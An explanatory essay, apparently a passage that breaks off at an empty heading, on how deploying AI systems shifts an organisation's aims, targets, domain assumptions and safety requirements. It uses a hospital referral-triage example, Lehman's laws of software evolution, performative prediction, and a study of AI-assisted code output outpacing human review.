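# How deploying an AI system changes the deploying organisation's goals and safety requirements

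## Goals, requirements and specifications, and what can change after deployment

Before anyone uses an AI system, the organisation adopting it usually has purposes for the system and a written account of what the system must do and how safe it must be. Use then changes the work around the system, and sometimes changes what the organisation expects or wants. Most of the terms for distinguishing these changes come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for and what would count as success. The deploying organisation uses the system in its own work or services, and the developer builds the system or the model underneath it. The same organisation may do both.

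### A hospital that sorts referrals

When a general practitioner refers a patient to a specialist, someone at the hospital reads the referral letter and decides how soon the patient should come in and for what. The gastroenterology department at NHS Lothian, the public health service for Edinburgh and its surroundings, receives 16,000 new referrals a year, according to NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway*. Consultants at the city's Western General Hospital sorted 30 to 40 letters a day. At four or five minutes a letter, this took two hours to three hours twenty minutes of specialist time. Routine patients waited up to 52 weeks. A check on a sample of letters found that clinicians' decisions varied considerably.

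NHS Lothian worked with the consultancy Deloitte to introduce RITA, a system trained on 12,000 past referrals to predict the urgency of a new referral and the patient's next step. From January 2019, RITA ran alongside clinicians so that the project team could compare its choices with theirs. A live trial followed in January 2020 on two low-risk groups of patients, with clinicians reviewing each automated decision. RITA has since automatically sorted 40% to 50% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer.

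Suppose another hospital adopts a similar system. Its *aim*, an end that it pursues for its own sake or as its mission, is to treat patients well. A *target* is a measurable level of performance meant to serve an aim, such as sorting 95% of letters within two working days. The hospital could meet that target but fail in its aim by sorting every letter quickly and badly. A *requirement* is a condition that stakeholders (patients, clinicians, managers and anyone else with an interest) want to hold in the world once the system is in use, such as a patient with warning signs of cancer seeing a specialist within 14 days. Targets and requirements overlap when a contract turns one into the other, but managers use targets to judge how well the service is doing, whereas designers use requirements to establish what the system must help to bring about.

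The designers also need a *specification*, which describes how the system itself must behave, and *domain assumptions*, which are statements about the world outside the system that the design relies on. Two of these assumptions are that GPs mention warning signs in their letters and that staff check the system's output carefully.

"Goal" can mean an aim, a target or a requirement, and researchers use the word inconsistently. Chopra (2012) notes in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* that some treat a requirement as a goal that a single component is responsible for, while others treat goals as the reasons behind requirements.

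### How assumptions and specification together guarantee a requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the standard account of how these pieces fit together in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave sums up its view of the environment, where requirements are concerned, in the phrase "it is the only thing". The hospital's requirement concerns patients and appointments, and neither is inside a computer. The system has contact only with the text of a letter and with a field in the booking software. Something has to connect those to the patient, and the domain assumptions do that work. In symbols:

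K, S ⊢ R

The requirement R follows from the domain assumptions K and the specification S together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E for K and stresses that R must follow from the two with no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument needs another fact about the world, that fact is a missing assumption. Jackson also separates the statements by grammatical mood. R is a wish, while K is a claim about what is true whatever the machine does.

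For the hospital, the pieces might look like this:

- R: in any year, at most 1 in 200 patients with warning signs of cancer waits more than 14 days to see a specialist.
- S: the system marks as urgent at least 95% of the letters that describe warning signs.
- K1: GPs describe the warning signs in the letter whenever the patient has them.
- K2: booking staff find an appointment within the 14 days for every letter marked urgent.
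- K3: a nurse rereads the routine pile every day, finds at least 90% of the urgent letters that the system has put there by mistake, and marks them urgent.

Suppose 2,000 patients a year have warning signs. By K1, 2,000 letters describe those signs. By S, the system marks at least 1,900 of the letters as urgent, which leaves at most 100 in the routine pile. By K3, the nurse misses at most 10 of those 100, and by K2, the other patients all get an appointment in time. Ten in 2,000 is 1 in 200, so R holds.

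The words "in any year" are necessary because, as Chopra points out, nobody can tell whether a bare percentage has been satisfied or violated until someone fixes the set of cases to count. The hospital has to measure the 90% on letters that the system got wrong, because the nurse may misread a vaguely worded letter for the same reason that the software did. A trial on ordinary letters would overstate the nurse's accuracy. Requirements with percentages are awkward in general, and van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, an appraisal of Jackson's work, found little support for reasoning about them.

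Now suppose that after a year of finding few mistakes, the nurse begins to skim and catches only half of the mistakes. Fifty patients, or 1 in 40, then wait too long. The software still satisfies S, and it would pass any test of the software alone.

*Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, analyses a well-known aviation case of the same kind in these terms. The requirement was that an Airbus must not engage its thrust reversers in the air. The software could sense only the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels, so its designers assumed that a plane on the ground would have at least 6.3 tons on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. When Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in 1993, wind kept the weight off one landing gear and the wheels slid on water. The software blocked the reversers for several seconds, as specified,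 and the plane overran the runway. The designers' assumption was unsafe for wet and windy landings from the start, whereas the hospital's assumption about the nurse was true at first and later became false.

Jackson gives a reason to expect failures like the hospital's. A new system almost always changes its environment significantly, so K has to describe the environment as it will be with the system running. K is therefore partly a forecast, and Jackson singles out human habits and skills as notoriously hard to predict. (Meir Lehman, who studied how software evolves, based his account of programs embedded in the world on a related observation.) These changes also limit what a parallel run like RITA's can establish. Comparing the system's choices with those of clinicians who are still deciding for themselves is a good test of S, but it cannot show how carefully the same clinicians will check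 the system's choices once it decides first.

Van Lamsweerde distinguishes two kinds of assumption in K. Some are hypotheses about how things are, and the designers can only check whether they hold. Others, which he calls expectations, prescribe what people should do, although the machine cannot make them do it. K3 is an expectation. The hospital can support it with a written procedure, training and enough time for the nurse to do the work, so fixing a failure of K3 may not require new software.

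### Four different events after deployment

Organisations often say that their requirements "changed" once a system was in use. That phrase can cover four quite different events.

| Event | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| A requirement that always existed comes to light | GPs complain that decisions now arrive without a reason. Consultants used to add a line of explanation, and the hospital always wanted them to, but nobody wrote it down. |
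| A domain assumption becomes false | The nurse now catches half of the system's mistakes instead of nine in ten. |
| A target moves | Managers who asked for sorting within two working days now ask for it within an hour. |
| An aim changes | The hospital adopts a new mission: finding illness among people whom no GP has referred. |

Only the new target and the new mission are changes in what the hospital wants. This is clear if we imagine asking its managers about each situation the day before the system arrived. They would have wanted the line of explanation and objected to a nurse who missed half of the errors, so their wishes on both matters are unchanged. But they would have been content with two working days, and searching for illness in the general population was not part of their mission. A new target changes how much the hospital demands in pursuit of the same aim, while a new mission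 changes the aim from which its targets and requirements come.

The test depends on people accurately remembering what they wanted before deployment, and hindsight can distort their memory. A manager who has seen letters sorted in seconds may sincerely believe that the hospital always wanted them sorted within the hour. Old records help correct for this. For example, the consultants' explanations in letters from before deployment are good evidence that the requirement is older than the system. The test is harder to apply when people had wished for something but never asked for it because it seemed impossible. This is probably best counted as a moved target, because the level that the hospital treats as adequate has changed.

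The formal relation does not settle such cases. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) restate it for machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from data and whose assumptions often go unstated. Their method searches for realistic situations in which the domain assumptions (K) and specification (S) fail to deliver the requirement (R). Engineers can then change the specification, for instance by retraining the model or moving a decision threshold, revise the domain assumptions to make the limits of safe operation explicit, or refine the requirement to capture more precisely what stakeholders need. When the researchers tried the method on a simulated automatic braking system, they found failures with child pedestrians, with people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. They took the failures in extreme fog as a sign that the assumptions about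 where the car would operate had been too loose.

Changing the requirement is the repair that needs the most scrutiny, because a revised R looks the same whether the organisation has discovered an old need, formed a new one, or lowered its standard because the system could not meet it. The Carnegie Mellon chapter lists weaker requirements among the options when assumptions prove unrealistic. That may be sensible for a product recommender. If the hospital relaxed 1 in 200 to 1 in 40, someone would have decided to allow 40 more patients a year to wait too long, and K, S ⊢ R has no place to record who decided it or why. Later formal models extend the relation to represent changing goals.

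### Safety requirements and who owns them

A *safety requirement* keeps the risk of a named harm at or below a level judged tolerable. The 14-day rule is a safety requirement because it limits the risk that a cancer grows while the patient waits, and 1 in 200 is the tolerable level. The line of explanation for GPs also protected patients if GPs had been using those lines to spot wrong decisions, even though it looks like a courtesy. A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is a letter with warning signs that stays in the routine pile after the nurse has passed over it. It is a hazard even though many of the patients concerned will turn out not to have cancer.

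Under-triage, or classing a referral as less urgent than it is, matters more than over-triage. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, had 23 large language models sort 20 constructed referrals into five classes, each defined by the longest safe wait, from one day to twelve months. The best models matched the consensus of four specialists on 18 of the 20. That is a good result, because the specialists, working separately, all chose the same class in only half of the cases. However, the scoring accepted either of two neighbouring classes for eight referrals. Overall accuracy also treats errors in both directions alike, and some otherwise strong models still under-triaged even with detailed instructions. Roberts recommends a bias towards urgency, mandatory clinician review of the most urgent categories and continuous audit of under-triage. Catching under-triage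 depends mostly on the audit, because clinicians who review only the most urgent categories will not see an urgent referral that the system has marked routine.

Organisations use a *safety case* to justify their belief that such requirements hold. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022), from the London mental health and community trust ELFT, defines a safety case as applying to a particular use, environment and stage in the system's life. Because the definition includes the environment, a change in K can invalidate the case even if the software stays the same. A *re-evaluation trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that requires the organisation to reassess the system, such as the nurse catching fewer than 90% of the mistakes in each of two consecutive months.

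When the developer and the deploying organisation are different bodies, neither controls the whole argument. The hospital is responsible for R, since its patients bear the harm, and the developer can answer for S. They share responsibility for K, which is awkward because the developer's argument relies on a nurse whom only the hospital can employ. England's rules for health software divide the work similarly, with one standard for manufacturers (DCB0129) and another for deploying organisations (DCB0160). NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes both as mandatory. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the manufacturer must share its safety case report, which covers any safeguards it has transferred to the user. The deploying organisation must then assess how the system will be used in its setting and identify local risks.

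The deploying organisation cannot simply rely on the developer's figures. In *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, a protocol for a review of the field, Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) plan to interpret each study's results only against that study's own clinical pathway and standard of correct sorting. A figure of 95% from one hospital's letters may not hold for another's.

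General-purpose models complicate the division further. Their developers may publish a *model specification*, a written description of how the model should behave across all uses, which will not include this hospital's 14-day rule. The deploying organisation has to add such rules in a prompt, and so writes part of S itself. The detailed prompt in Roberts's experiment instructed the models to choose the longest wait that would not endanger a patient's life or vital organs, and to ignore pain and any psychological or social effects. A hospital that counts pain relief as part of treating patients well would need a different prompt. Someone there has to notice that writing the prompt also means taking a position on the hospital's aims.

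The central question is which of the four events deployment causes, how it causes them, and what that means for safety requirements. Timing alone is weak evidence that deployment caused an event. The nurse's catch rate may fall because the nurse has come to trust the system, or because the hospital cut nursing hours for unrelated reasons. One event can also cause another. A one-hour target leaves less time to reread the routine pile, so managers who want only faster sorting may make K3 false without changing the software or the safety requirement. Studies that measure accuracy before deployment cannot trace such effects, and most research on referral sorting is of that type. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies published up to February 2024. Eight described prototypes, and only one system, in Chile, was in live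 use in a hospital, where staff used it voluntarily to correct human misclassifications.

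## How using a system changes the problem it was built to solve

Ordinary use of the sorting system alone made the hospital's assumption about its nurse false. Meir Lehman argued that something like this happens to every program that does a job in the human world. Godfrey and German (2013), in *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws*, quote his summary: "The moment you install that program, the environment changes." Lehman came to the idea at IBM, which asked him in 1968 to study how its programmers worked.

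### Programs that become part of what they model

Lehman divided programs into two main types. An *S-type* program is judged only by whether it satisfies a formal specification in the mathematical sense. *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) gives the example of compilers, which translate a programming language into machine instructions. An *E-type* program automates a human activity or addresses some other real-world problem, and it is acceptable only if it satisfies the people who depend on its results. The hospital's sorting system is E-type, and any S-type component inside it becomes E-type once the hospital is using it. For example, a routine that lists patients alphabetically may be provably correct but still become a nuisance when the clinic wants the most urgent patients at the top.

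Lehman argues that because the world has an unlimited number of properties and a program is finite, every program omits almost all of them, and each omission amounts to an assumption that the missing property does not matter. Lehman and Ramil conclude that every E-type program contains an infinite set of assumptions, many of which nobody made consciously. Their examples include particle accelerator control software that ignored the moon's pull, and programs that stored years as two digits. The hospital's K1 to K3 are enough to derive its requirement on paper, but each depends on further conditions. For instance, K1 may hold only while GPs write their own letters.

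Once people use the program, it "has become a part of the world it models," as Lehman wrote in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (1980). An accurate model of referrals at the hospital would have to include the sorting system and its effects. GPs may word their referrals differently if they know that software reads them first. The nurse's job of rereading the routine pile did not exist before the system was installed. If the designers changed the program to allow for these effects, the new version would have effects of its own.

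People also learn from using a system. Lehman, in *Process Improvement*, argues that experience produces "new perceptions, needs and opportunities" and so changes the criteria by which users judge whether they are satisfied. When consultants judged urgency in their heads, managers could not ask for a weekly count of urgent referrals from each GP practice. Once the system stores a prediction for every letter, managers can easily ask for that count, and the hospital may soon regard a system without it as deficient. Sometimes people use a system for far more than it was designed to do. Godfrey and German give the example of virtual machine platforms such as VMware, which were originally meant to run software written for different operating systems but which users put to a surprising variety of other purposes.

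Developers respond to users' new demands by releasing a new version, which leads to further demands. Lehman's first law is therefore that an E-type system must be continually adapted or it becomes progressively less satisfactory. Under his more sceptical *principle of software uncertainty*, nobody can guarantee that the next run of an E-type program will be satisfactory, however good its record and even if it meets a formal specification, because any of the infinitely many assumptions it rests on may become false.

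Lehman's argument accounts for three of the four events that can follow deployment: use can reveal an old requirement, falsify a domain assumption or change a target. The argument gives much less reason to expect the fourth, a change of aim. A hospital that now wants weekly counts may want them in order to treat patients well, which was always its aim.

### The evidence for Lehman's laws

Lehman's first evidence came from OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. He plotted its size in modules against release number and found that it grew along a fairly regular trend with a ripple in it. He took this pattern as a sign of feedback between users, who pressed for more functions, and managers, who held back when rapid change caused problems. *A model of large program development* (1976), which Lehman wrote with his IBM colleague Laszlo Belady, likens a maintenance project to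 "a self-regulating organism". After release 20 the growth of OS/360 became erratic, and Lehman blamed over-ambitious growth targets.

Lehman published three laws of software evolution in 1974, and by 1996 there were eight. The FEAST projects (Feedback, Evolution And Software Technology), which began in 1996, tested them on industrial systems. These included the core of an operating system from the computer maker ICL, a banking system, a defence system and a real-time system from Lucent Technologies. Lehman and Ramil report that six of the eight laws were broadly consistent with the data. They were still investigating the fourth, and the data neither supported nor contradicted the seventh.

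Researchers then turned to open-source software, whose full history anyone can inspect. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), a review of forty years of work, tabulates the results of nine such studies. The table below shows them alongside the FEAST results.

| Law | Content | FEAST systems | Nine open-source studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | Without adaptation, a system becomes less satisfactory | Consistent | Supported in all nine |
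| II. Increasing complexity | Changes make a system more complex unless someone works to prevent it | Consistent | Contradicted in eight |
| III. Self-regulation | The process of change regulates itself | Consistent | Contradicted in five |
| IV. Organisational stability | The average rate of work on a system stays roughly constant | Not settled | Contradicted in seven, in one of them only partly |
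| V. Familiarity | Growth per release tends to decline | Consistent | Contradicted in four and partly in a fifth |
| VI. Continuing growth | A system needs more and more functions to keep users satisfied | Consistent | Supported in all nine |
| VII. Declining quality | Quality appears to decline unless developers adapt the system to its surroundings | Not settled | Contradicted in three |
| VIII. Feedback | Many interacting feedback loops drive the process | Consistent | Contradicted in one |

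Critics had attacked the laws from the start because the first three rested on a single, perhaps unusual, system and Lehman had not defined his terms precisely. In 1982 the researcher M. J. Lawrence applied statistical tests to several systems and, according to Herraiz and colleagues, found support for the first two laws but not for the third, fourth or fifth. Lehman and Ramil object that Lawrence did not address how such tests could work on very small data sets. The objection is fair, but data sets too small to refute the laws could not establish them either. The list of unsettled laws also varied. Herraiz and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Lehman and his collaborators that left the fifth and seventh open, and a 1999 paper that left only the second.

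The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became the best-known counterexample. In 2000 Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that it was growing faster and faster, whereas the laws predict that accumulating complexity will slow growth. Lehman called Linux an anomaly and objected that the study had counted lines of code instead of modules, although none of his laws specifies a measure. A closer analysis in 2010 found that the accelerating curve was a series of straight segments, and that Linux satisfied most of the laws. These results depend so much on the choice of measure that they are a weak basis for predicting how any particular system will grow.

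Critics also objected to calling something a "law" when people direct it and could presumably direct it differently. Lehman replied that he chose the word precisely because people are involved. In his view, the laws describe organisational and social forces that software developers cannot control and have to accept, as a trader has to accept supply and demand. According to Godfrey and German, he and his co-authors later explained that they meant laws in the social-science sense and did not expect exact, invariant relationships. This defence is reasonable, but it reduces the claim to a tendency, which can hold despite many counterexamples.

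The first and sixth laws have held up best and matter most to a deploying organisation, but the evidence for them is weaker than "nine out of nine" suggests. The first law concerns what happens to a system that nobody adapts. The studies mostly measured the size and complexity of systems that people were adapting, and did not track users' satisfaction with a system left alone. Herraiz and colleagues also do not count projects that have stopped evolving as E-type, which makes the law partly true by definition. In addition, a program's size does not show why it grew. Developers may have been responding to needs that use had created, to an omission in the original requirements, or to a new tax law. The data therefore show convincingly that successful software keeps changing, but not how much of the change comes from use.

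### When a model shifts the data it is judged on

When a model learns from data, the effect of using it can be quantified. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded a field that studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to changes in their data by retraining the model on newer data, and Perdomo and colleagues studied when this process stabilises.

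Consider a simple case. A hospital forecasts daily demand for its endoscopy clinic and opens that many appointments. When GPs see free appointments, they refer some patients whom they would otherwise have kept under observation. If the forecast is θ, average demand is 10 + 0.5θ patients a day. The first data come from a period when the forecast was zero and the clinic opened no appointments in advance, so average demand was 10. Each time the hospital retrains the model, the new forecast equals the average demand that the old forecast produced:

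θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5θₜ

The first retrained forecast is 10 patients a day. With that forecast in use, 15 arrive, so the next forecast is 15. Demand then rises to 17.5 and, after another retraining, to 18.75, gradually approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces an average demand of 20, so further retraining doesn't change it. Anyone monitoring the forecasting error would see it fall from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25 and conclude that the model was getting better at predicting demand. But the forecasts have caused demand to nearly double from its starting level.

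All of this can happen without anyone gaming the system. The GPs in the example refer patients because there is room for them, not to manipulate the forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, does include the case of borrowers who change their financial details to get a better credit score. But it rejects the idea that performative prediction is just a new name for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

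To state the general result, let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible average loss on the data that its own use produces, treating those data as given:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_stable)

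Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on how strongly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues call the reaction *ε-sensitive* if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance you would have to move the data in one distribution to turn it into the other. If raising the clinic's forecast by 1 moves the whole distribution of demand up by 0.5, then ε is 0.5.

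Two properties of the loss matter as well. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the clinic's squared error, (z − θ)², both γ and β equal 2, so ε must be below 1. The multiplier is 0.5, so the gap to 20 halved each round.

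If the coefficient is 1, each extra appointment attracts one extra patient, and retraining produces forecasts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and so on. Every forecast is 10 too low, and no stable forecast exists. With a coefficient of 1.2, the shortfall grows from 12 to 14.4 to 17.3. A real clinic would eventually run out of patients or money, so the straight-line formula could not hold for ever, but by then the hospital would have a very different service. Feedback can also be negative, as when drivers avoid a road because an app has predicted a traffic jam there. With a coefficient of −1, forecasts alternate between 10 and 0. Perdomo and colleagues show that their condition is tight, meaning that once ε reaches γ/β, retraining never settles in some cases.

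Stability is also different from being the best model available. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ)

For the clinic, both definitions give 20, provided that the day-to-day variation in demand stays the same. They give different answers in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of heads, and the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable model forecasts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The optimal model's forecast is further from the actual chance of heads, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183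 against 0.188), because the higher forecast moves the coin further from even odds and makes it easier to predict.

A bank's model could reduce its error in the same way, by making risky borrowers default more reliably. Neither the bank nor its customers would want that result, but "optimal" here refers only to the loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak and the loss meets conditions similar to those for convergence. Where feedback is strong, an organisation has more reason to ask whether its developers are looking for a stable model or an optimal one.

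### Retraining under strong feedback

The guarantee for weak feedback does not cover models with a large influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining can settle even then, if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In the paper's basic case, the average outcome equals this part, called the *stable signal*, plus a coefficient b times the prediction. The clinic's formula has the same form, with a stable signal of 10.

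Hardt's method adds a penalty for large predictions. If the penalty is δ times the square of the prediction, the clinic's retraining rule becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (10 + bθₜ)/(1 + δ)

For positive feedback, the forecasts converge whenever δ is greater than b − 1. The case b = 1 had no stable point, but with δ set to 1 the forecasts are 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and they approach 10. However, a forecast of 10 brings in 20 patients, so the hospital's steady forecast is half of true demand every day.

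Hardt states that the ranking of alternatives survives strong feedback but the absolute numbers do not. The ranking may be enough for a video platform. If 90% of a click depends on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, suitable retraining eventually ranks items by quality. A clinic deciding how many nurses to employ, however, needs the absolute number.

Even the ranking is reliable only if feedback is about equally strong for every item. In Hardt's formulas, the feedback coefficient b can vary between items, and without a penalty the stable prediction for each item is its signal divided by 1 − b. Suppose the signal is video quality, and one video has a quality of 10 and a coefficient of 0.5, while another has a quality of 8 and a coefficient of 0.7. Their stable predictions are 20 and 26.7, so the worse video ranks first. An organisation would have to know how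 feedback differs across its cases before relying on the ranking.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. In the original clinic example, the forecast rose from 10 to 15 and then to 17.5. The second increase is half the first, so the coefficient is 0.5. The hospital can then calculate that 10 patients a day would come whatever the forecast and that the stable forecast is 20, without waiting for retraining to get there. This helps an organisation work out how much of a change it caused itself.

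The calculation is sensitive to other changes in demand, however. If the underlying demand had risen from 10 to 11 before the last round for an unrelated reason, the forecasts would have been 10, 15 and 18.5. The ratio would be 0.7, and the hospital would expect demand to settle at 26.7 instead of the correct 22. Hardt notes that the method no longer isolates the feedback when the environment changes, unless one knows more about how it is changing. His derivation also uses exact averages, whereas a hospital has a few months of noisy data.

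The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote, which some researchers fear will degrade until they collapse. In Hardt's analysis, each round of training multiplies a model's distance from the distribution of real text by the share of its training data that is synthetic. If 10% of the data are real, about 22 rounds reduce the distance to a tenth of its initial value. The analysis assumes unlimited data, perfect training and real text that does not change in response to the models. A hospital that retrained its sorting system on past decisions would face a similar problem, since staff would have made most of those decisions by accepting the system's proposals. Letters that clinicians had sorted without seeing the system's choice would serve as the equivalent of real text.

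### What performative prediction leaves out

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is used. The nurse in the referral example breaks that assumption by checking the same software less carefully as time passes. Hardt allows the reaction to vary over time and shows that the first model's influence fades if feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty. But if the reaction keeps changing, retraining may never settle on a single model.

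The basic framework of Perdomo and colleagues also cannot define the effect of deployment itself. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that it compares models with one another but never with having no model. Having no forecast is different from having a forecast of zero. Before the clinic had a model, its manager may have opened 12 appointments a day out of habit, and patients may have done better then. A model can therefore be stable and accurate and still leave the organisation worse off than having no model.

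The theory has also rarely been tested against measurements of how people react in practice. Perdomo and colleagues ran their experiments on real credit records but calculated the applicants' reactions from a formula. Their results can illustrate how retraining behaves for a given ε, but a bank would still have to find out its own ε.

The loss function stays the same in every round, so the clinic's model has the same task at the end as at the start, to minimise squared forecasting error. The mathematics therefore does not capture Lehman's claim that using a system changes people's criteria of satisfaction. To capture it, the loss would have to depend on experience with the model. For example, if the clinic copes well with 20 patients a day, its managers might raise the target to 25. Its doctors might instead conclude that most of the additional patients did not need an endoscopy, and so doubt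 that accurate forecasts of demand help the clinic treat patients well. In both cases, the model's forecasting error would stay as low as before.

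## How gains in performance become higher targets

When a clinic copes well with its workload, its managers can either raise its target or leave the staff some slack. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, argued that organisations habitually use up the slack. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), he calls this the *law of stretched systems*, which holds that every system operates at the limit of its capacity and that people will use any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity".

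### The law of stretched systems

Woods's main illustration is Cordesman and Wagner's 1996 review of equipment in the Gulf War, which he quotes with the military terms replaced by general ones. Designers had meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but it almost never lightened the operators' work, because commanders used each advance to ask them to do more, faster and in more complex ways. Cordesman and Wagner attribute this to effective leaders exploiting every advance to the limit.

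The Gulf War is a favourable case for the law, because a commander who leaves capacity unused may lose to one who does not. Woods thinks that the same passage could have come from a study of health care or air traffic management, where demands for performance and efficiency create the pressure. But a hospital has no enemy, so the pressure on its managers to use every spare minute is probably weaker and more variable.

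Woods and his colleague Dekker also described a pattern that tends to occur after a workplace adopts new technology. Following this pattern, managers at the hospital that sorts referrals might introduce the one-hour target, leaving less time to catch mistakes. Suppose the software handles one GP practice's letters badly because they list symptoms at the end. The nurse notices, keeps a private list of such practices and rereads their letters first.

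Because the nurse's workaround succeeds, the designers see few mistakes reaching patients and conclude that the software copes with every kind of letter. Managers conclude that the one-hour target is comfortable and consider a shorter one. Then a replacement nurse who has never seen the list misses an urgent letter, and the hospital's investigators blame human error. Woods and Dekker argue that staff adapt because they are responsible for the result, and that their adaptations hide the difficulty from designers and from anyone who later reviews a failure. One increase in a target can therefore lead to another, because managers cannot see how close the staff already are to their limit.

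### The substitution myth

Woods found that people who promote a new technology tend to describe it as a machine taking over a role from an error-prone person while the rest of the work stays the same. He calls this the *substitution myth*. He thinks it is false because giving a machine a larger role changes what the people around it do and how they cooperate.

Chatbots provide some evidence that deploying AI creates new work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots were likely to matter most. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained staff to use them. Checking the quality of AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance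 made up 35% of the new AI-related work. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. Most users reported no new tasks, however, so for many people adopting chatbots may have been nearly as simple as promoters suggested.

The myth leads to a planning error when managers set targets. A manager who learns that AI halves the time needed to write code may double the target for code, assuming that everyone who handles the code afterwards can carry on as before.

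Suppose a software team has 40 reviewer hours a week and 80 changes to review, so each change gets 30 minutes. If AI helps the developers write 160 changes and reviewer hours stay the same, each change gets only 15 minutes. The team can avoid this only by reviewing fewer changes or adding reviewer hours.

| Situation | Reviewer hours | Changes written | Changes a person reads | Minutes per change read |
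|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Reviewers read everything, faster | 40 | 160 | 160 | 15 |
| Reviewers read half | 40 | 160 | 80 | 30 |
| The company doubles reviewer hours | 80 | 160 | 160 | 30 |

A manager who tracks only the number of changes written would see the same success in the last three rows, even if a safety requirement depended on those changes being checked.

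### A company that ordered a doubling

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. Their data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

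In Woods's law, people exploit an improvement after it happens, but here management set the target before most of the improvement had happened. The announcement made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and rose further as they kept using it. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5, and they cannot tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

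The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked somewhat more, with active days rising from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and the share of activity outside normal hours rising from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain, so most of it came from a faster pace. That may not have meant harder work for developers, since by the end the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

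The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. In the time budget above, that would mean 60 reviewer hours for 248 changes, or about 14.5 minutes each. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. Because the total had tripled, that was still more pull requests than before, but the number without a human reviewer's comment had roughly quadrupled.

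Reviewers at other organisations are commenting less too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024 across 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. The fall was similar whether or not a pull request showed signs of AI use. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, which means much of the change was in how closely they engaged with the code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, though, because cleaner or more repetitive code may need fewer of them.

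At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, possibly because the old reviews contained some slack. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, since many defects, incidents and maintenance problems don't lead to reversals. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not determine whether the bugs were old or new.

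The data end in the month the company reached its target. Later data on whether management raised the target would have tested Woods's law more directly than anything in the study.

### More code and more finished software

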